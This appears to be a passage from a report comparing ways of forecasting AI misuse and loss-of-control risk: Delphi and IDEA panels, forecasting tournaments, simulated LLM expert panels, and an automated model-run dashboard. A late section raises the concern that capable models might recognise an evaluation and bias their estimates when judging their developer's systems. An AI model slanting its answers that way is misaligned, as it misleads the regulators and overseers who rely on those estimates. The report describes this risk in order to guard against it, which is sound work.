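Panellists discussing biological weapons may reveal details that would help an attacker. In a written Delphi, a facilitator can remove such details before passing comments on. The process won't necessarily produce agreement. Eurasia Review's *Experts Disagree Over Bioweapons Threat* describes a Delphi study of 59 experts whose opinions stayed quite diverse. In many cases, the biological scientists thought bioweapons use was less likely than the other experts did.

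Tournaments can't score forecasts of catastrophe in time for either risk, but misuse offers far more related questions that they can score. The institute's 2026 panel forecast the cybercrime losses that Americans report to the FBI, which were nearly $21 billion in 2025. The median expert expected $25 billion for 2026 if AI progress is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid. For 2031 the medians were $46 billion and $70 billion. Losses roughly doubled in the three years to 2025, and at that rate they would reach about $87 billion in 2031, so even the rapid-progress median implies slower growth. The FBI's totals will show who forecasts cybercrime well, but not how much of it AI caused.

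Delphi works better than IDEA for loss of control, though no design works well. Much of the early work is finding out what panellists mean by the term, and a facilitator can use a written round to collect their definitions and split the question into separate outcomes before asking for any numbers. A meeting would clear up misunderstandings faster, but a confident speaker could easily sway the group without adding evidence, because panellists have few private facts to exchange and start from general views about AI. An organiser who prefers IDEA should therefore run several separate groups.

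Delphi can't supply knowledge the panelists lack, and the panel's final figure will mostly reflect who is on it. Jackson and colleagues expect practical understanding of how AI works to spread, which should make it easier to find malware specialists or biologists who also know AI. Participants in their workshop doubted that the most technical and novel knowledge would spread too. Estimating the risk of loss of control depends heavily on that knowledge, and no older profession has spent decades dealing with the problem.

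### Why the published figures can't rank the designs

A reader comparing recent headlines might conclude that Delphi alarms experts and forecasting panels calm them, or the reverse, depending on which figures the headlines quote.

| | Large Delphi study | Longitudinal panel: catastrophe | Longitudinal panel: smaller harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | More than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or harm such as the collapse of democracy | More than a tenth of humanity dies within five years | At least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage |
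| Cause | AI with dangerous capabilities | AI, by any route | AI, by any route |
| Period | Five years to 2030 | To 2030 | To the end of 2050 |
| Assumption | Companies and governments carry on as now | Slow or rapid AI progress | None |
| Panel | 120 specialists who claimed knowledge of this risk | AI experts | AI experts |
| Figure | Mean of 21.5% | Median of 0.08% (slow) or 1% (rapid) | Median of 62% |

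The 62% and the 0.08% come from the same panel in the same survey. They are nearly 800 times apart because the institute asked about different events over different periods. Differences between designs would have to be very large to be noticeable beside a gap of that size.

The studies define harm very differently. A tenth of humanity is about 800 million people, 800 times the Delphi study's threshold for deaths. However, the Delphi study's "catastrophic" level and the longitudinal panel's "smaller" event share a financial threshold of $100 billion. A cyberattack costing $120 billion with no deaths would count as a catastrophe in the Delphi study and as a smaller harm in the panel's survey, and would not count towards the 0.08%. The panel's forecasters most often expected the smaller event to come from cyberattacks and from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, so the 62%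 isn't mainly a forecast of loss of control.

If the longitudinal panel's 62% were spread evenly over the years to 2050, the chance by the end of 2030 would be about 16%. That is below the Delphi study's 21.5% for the same period, although the panel's event has a much lower death threshold and includes every way AI could cause those deaths.

The method of combining answers is another difference. The interval around the 21.5% mean, 16.9% to 26.4%, implies a standard deviation of about 27 percentage points among the 120 panellists. If their answers followed a beta distribution with that mean and standard deviation, the median would be about 9%. The real median may be higher or lower, and can be calculated from the study's public data. Using the median instead of the mean could plausibly halve the headline figure.

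The choice of panellists also affects the estimate. In the 2022 tournament, the AI experts' median for a catastrophe by 2030 was 0.35%, 35 times the superforecasters' 0.01%. Saeri and colleagues cite both figures and warn that their own looser definition of catastrophe makes comparison difficult. But in their introduction, they say the tournament's forecasters estimated a 3% chance of human extinction from AI. That was the AI experts' median, and the superforecasters' was 0.38%.

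To compare the methods fairly, an organiser would have to give the same question to similar people, assign them at random to a Delphi, an IDEA panel or a tournament, and combine the answers by one rule. If opinions were as spread out as those in the Delphi study, even 120 people answering alone in each design would reveal only gaps of about ten percentage points or more between the averages. Panellists who talk to each other do not give independent answers, so the organiser would need many small panels for each design. Nobody has published such a trial for AI misuse or loss of control.

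## Panels of simulated experts

Few specialists know both AI and a field such as malware, so some organisers now use copies of a language model as panellists, which can produce hundreds of estimates in an hour.

### From a persona to a combined figure

In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) use language models for every role in a Delphi. For cybersecurity questions, they adapted five personas from SaferAI's work: a specialist who defends company networks, an engineer who takes malware apart, an AI security researcher, a threat analyst from the intelligence services and a compliance officer. Each persona is a short description that the organiser puts before the question.

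The organiser sends the same question and evidence to a language model five times, with a different persona each time. Each session returns an estimate, a plausible range and a written rationale. No session can see another's answer, so the first-round estimates are separate. Another copy of the model acts as mediator and writes an anonymous summary of the answers, and each persona then revises or confirms its estimate. The panel's estimate is usually the mean of the final answers, or the median when a few are very high.

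Lorenz and Fritz repeated SaferAI's ransomware elicitation with a panel of simulated experts. It took 11 minutes and cost about $11 with OpenAI's GPT-5.1, and cost $76 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. The human experts needed up to a month of part-time work.

### Tests with known answers

Lorenz and Fritz tested their panels on the success rates of AI agents on three hacking benchmarks, where the true scores were known. They hid one agent's score, showed the panel the other agents' scores and asked it to estimate the hidden one. The estimates from the GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1 panels were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average and had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.98 with the true scores. Guessing the average of the other agents' scores was off by 12 to 20 points.

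The models could have memorised the scores for Cybench, the oldest of the three benchmarks. Lorenz and Fritz therefore asked the models for those scores with no other information, and the errors were about three to four times as large.

These are good results, but the task is quite different from a regulator's question. Most of the accuracy came from knowing which AI model powered each agent. With the names and the benchmark's description removed, the correlation on Cybench was slightly negative, and with both restored it was 0.97. The panels could evidently place one AI model between others of known ability. Judging how much that ability would help a gang is a different skill, which the test didn't measure. Lorenz and Fritz also used only one round here, so the scores are no evidence that exchanging arguments helps.

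The panels were also overconfident. Their plausible ranges contained the true score in 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark, and Lorenz and Fritz warn readers not to treat the ranges as calibrated intervals.

### Agreement with human panels

When Lorenz and Fritz repeated SaferAI's seven-person pilot, the GPT-5.1 panel's estimates differed from those of human group A by 5 percentage points on average, and the Opus 4.1 panel's by 12.8. The two human groups differed from each other by 16.6 points. A panel's agreement with group A is therefore weak evidence of accuracy, since group B reached different estimates from the same material.

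Murray and colleagues made their own comparison for the ransomware study, using five personas on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The simulated probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away. This may be partly because both panels received the same baseline figures for attacks without AI. For quantities such as the number of attackers, the simulated estimates were up to 70% lower. These gaps compound when the risk model multiplies the estimates, and in some cases the increase in total risk based on the human panel was more than ten times the increase based on the simulated panel. SaferAI used only simulated experts for its other eight attack scenarios, so Murray and colleagues accept that the totals for those scenarios may be too low.

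The simulated experts also agreed with each other more than the human experts did, and their uncertainty corresponded less consistently to how far their estimates were from the group's. For some steps they estimated a lower uplift when the AI could solve a harder task, although they were told in the prompt that it could solve all the easier ones. Murray and colleagues suggest that the harder task may have looked less relevant to the step, or that their own ranking of the tasks was wrong. The human experts may have looked more consistent only because they saw all the tasks together and raised their answers in order. In early experiments, a second round didn't significantly change the quality of the simulated estimates, so SaferAI dropped it.

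Murray and colleagues say the simulated experts are often more conservative than people, but that seems to depend on the model. Lorenz and Fritz asked their two panels the same ransomware questions. The table gives the median answers for an AI system that can solve the hardest benchmark task, and the last row gives their product.

| | Baseline without AI | Human experts | GPT-5.1 panel | Opus 4.1 panel |
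|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |
| Attempts per year | 2,000 | 12,000 | 8,370 | 157,500 |

Switching the simulated panel from GPT-5.1 to Opus 4.1 multiplies its estimate of the number of attacks by 19. Panels run on models from the same company also differed. SaferAI's panel, which used Claude Sonnet 4.5, gave lower estimates than the human experts, while Lorenz and Fritz's panel, which used Claude Opus 4.1, gave far higher ones. The two studies used different prompts, which may explain part of this difference. The panels' written reasons don't explain the gap between GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1, because both panels cited the same limits on growth, such as law enforcement and a saturated market.

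The two comparisons aren't wholly separate pieces of evidence, since Mario Fritz is an author of both papers.

### A misreading that spread

One ransomware question asked for the average ransom. The information sheet listed a payment of $550,000 when a victim pays and a 30% chance that a victim pays. The human experts worked from $550,000, while four of the five personas on each model multiplied the two numbers and started from about $165,000.

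On Opus 4.1, the remaining persona read the question correctly and answered $575,000. The mediator noted in its summary that one expert was notably higher than the rest, and the persona cut its estimate to $275,000, explaining, "I was an outlier on the high side for ransom." This is a clear case of herding, because the summary contained no argument for the lower figure. On GPT-5.1, the persona that had read the question correctly kept its estimate and pointed out that others had probably mixed in the chance of payment.

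Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question and ran it again. Every persona's estimate for the least capable AI then fell within 6% of $550,000. They present the ability to rerun the question as an advantage of simulated panels, since correcting a human panel would have meant bringing back nine busy people. But the human answers had revealed the problem. A regulator with only the Opus panel would have seen four experts in agreement and a fifth moving toward their view.

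### The automated dashboard

On 11 September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced the Automated AI Risk Outlook, a public dashboard on which language models forecast catastrophes. The institute uses the four highest-scoring eligible models on a general index of AI capability, with at most one from each model family. At launch these were GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, and Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 from Anthropic. The headline figure is the unweighted median of their forecasts. The launch post doesn't describe any exchange of reasons between the models, so the dashboard is closer to a one-round survey than to a Delphi.

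The table compares the models' forecasts of an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity with the answers the institute's human experts gave to a similar question in May and June.

| By the end of | Four models | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |

Here the models forecast a higher risk than the people did. The four models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (Astra). The median of 6% is the average of the middle two forecasts, so both must have been between 4.5% and 7.5%. The median doesn't show that three models were fairly close together and Opus 5 was far below them.

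*The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) reports a forecast of less than 5% for 2050. The institute updates the dashboard regularly, so the forecast may have changed since launch, and a regulator who quotes it should record the date.

The institute's main argument for trusting the models is that in July 2026 one of them reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench, the institute's own forecasting test. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, explains that ForecastBench asks about events whose outcomes aren't yet known, so a model can't have memorised the answers. The questions come from prediction markets and databases of figures such as share prices. According to Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), parity means the scores were statistically indistinguishable, which is weaker than showing they were equal.

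Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, published before the July result, collects objections from forecasters. The human baseline dates from 2024, and the AI systems now answer different questions, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment for difficulty. Many questions concern weather, sport or finance, where quick access to data matters more than judgment. The test also scores several AI systems every two weeks, so one may eventually pass by luck. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, and *Tetlock Among the Machines* is by someone who works with a company that builds AI forecasters, so both have something to gain. Still, the objection about data-heavy questions seems right here, because skill at forecasting next month's share prices doesn't show skill at forecasting a catastrophe by 2050.

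The dashboard's conditional forecasts have even less support. Each model gave a higher probability of a catastrophe by 2030 when it assumed that AI would advance faster than it expected over the next six months, and the combined increase was a factor of 1.42. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the institute tested AI forecasters about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones.

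Harford sees one advantage in the dashboard's forecasts of smaller disasters, because people can observe such disasters and might learn something from them about larger ones. These forecasts will at least resolve, although scores on the rarest events will be weak evidence of skill.

### How many experts five personas are worth

Five personas on one model share its training data, so they're likely to make the same mistakes. Lorenz and Fritz found that in the first round of the ransomware questions, estimates from different personas on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points per task, while estimates from the same persona on different models differed by 4.8. After the mediator's summary, the gap between personas fell to 0.5 points, but the gap between models was still 4.4. Replacing the five specialists with five identical "superforecasters" changed the pilot estimates by only two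 or three points.

In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), Begin, Gho and colleagues put ten copies of a small language model in a simulated betting market on quiz questions. The copies' errors had a correlation of 0.70, so by the formula for correlated panellists the ten were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. Using forty copies made no difference. In a separate test, giving the copies different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, raised the equivalent number of independent forecasters from about 1.6 to 2.1. One cause of the correlation was a late stage of training that pushes a model towards the answers people prefer. In a larger model, this stage raised the correlation from 0.47 to 0.75, though it also made the model more accurate.

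The best reply from defenders of simulated panels is to use models from several companies. Begin and colleagues found a correlation of 0.40 between small models from four different families, so ten of them would be equivalent to about 2.2 independent models. The gain may be smaller for forecasts. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions with known results and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. At those levels, the three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters.

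That figure probably exaggerates the problem, because part of the correlation comes from luck in how events turn out. Suppose one forecaster says 40% to every question and another says 60%. Both are too low whenever an event happens and too high whenever it doesn't, so their errors have a correlation of exactly 1. People forecasting the same questions would share this luck too. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues more generally that any claim about models agreeing too much depends on what the researcher counts as independent and on which models and questions are sampled.

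Quiz questions avoid the problem of luck because the answers are fixed. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer. According to Begin and colleagues, it surveyed more than 350 models and found that shared errors were widespread and increased as models became more capable. If that holds for forecasting, the dashboard, by choosing the most capable models, also chooses those most likely to be wrong together.

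### Reading the human answers, and judging one's maker

A simulated panel that agrees with a human panel may have copied its answers. Lorenz and Fritz guarded against this by choosing two human studies that appeared after their models' training data ended. They acknowledge that their comparison with a 2019 panel on melting ice sheets lacks this protection. It is harder to tell whether the dashboard's models copied. The institute advertises forecasts based on the latest information, so the models may have found its experts' figures or the many published guesses about human extinction. An organiser could test for this by running the same questions with web access off and asking each model which published estimates it knows.

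A more awkward problem arises when the developer under review also made the estimator. Jackson and colleagues call this "epistemic circularity" and worry that more capable models might recognise an evaluation and bias their answers. SaferAI's study contains a mild case. Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced the estimates, and its own Cybench score set the ability level used to represent the best current AI, so it was in effect estimating how much harm criminals could do with a system like itself. All four forecasts on the dashboard come from two companies whose products a regulator might want to check.

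There's no evidence that either arrangement lowered the estimates. A regulator can look for bias by comparing how each company's model rates that company's systems and its rivals', with the names swapped in half of the runs. It can also leave out the developer's own model, or run models with public weights on its own computers. In Lorenz and Fritz's benchmark test, two such models, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5, did about as well as the commercial ones, but both were released after the benchmarks and may have been trained on the results. These measures don't remove errors that every company's model shares.

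### Reruns, logs and a place beside the human designs

Simulated panels are cheap to rerun, so an organiser can try things that no human panel would put up with, such as removing one piece of evidence to see which estimates depend on it, or putting the questions in a different order for each copy. Lorenz and Fritz reran their simulated ice-sheet panel with observations from after 2018, and its median estimates of sea-level rise fell by 11% to 28%. This widened the gap with the original human panel, whose estimate of the rise by 2050 under strong warming was already roughly twice the simulated one.

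Low cost also makes it easy to keep rerunning the panel until it gives the answer an organiser wants. At $11 a run, an organiser can try fifty wordings for $550 and publish only the one that gives a comfortable figure. As with the choice of aggregation rule, the safeguard is to announce the wording, the models and the number of runs in advance, and to publish every run.

The method's strongest feature is its log, which can record every prompt, estimate, summary and revision. The log doesn't rely on anyone's memory, and there are no experts whose names must be withheld so that they can speak candidly. But it can miss an important step. In the ransom question, the written rationales from Opus 4.1 never mentioned multiplying by 30%. Lorenz and Fritz found this only in the model's reasoning trace, the text it produces before answering, and some companies may not give auditors access to that.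 A company can also withdraw a model, after which nobody can repeat the run.

A simulated panel leaves a fuller record than Delphi, but its estimates are less independent than those from any of the three human designs. Private first estimates protect a human panel because its members know different things, whereas five copies of one model were trained on the same data. If the developer's report describes weak hacking tests, all five copies will probably start from the same figure that misled the ten specialists in the earlier example. People who investigate break-ins can also bring unpublished experience to an IDEA discussion, which a model lacks unless someone writes it down. Jackson and colleagues add that officials may trust human judgment more, even where models forecast just as well.

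A regulator can still use simulated panels before and alongside a human panel. Running a draft question through several models costs a few dollars and, as the ransom case shows, can reveal that the question can be read in two ways before nine experts spend a month on it. Simulated estimates can also fill in the less important numbers in a large risk model if a specialist checks them, as SaferAI did. If the regulator includes the models' estimates in the final figure, it should count each company's panel as one panellist, however many personas the panel contains, and take the uncertainty from the first round and from the differences between models, as Lorenz and Fritz advise.
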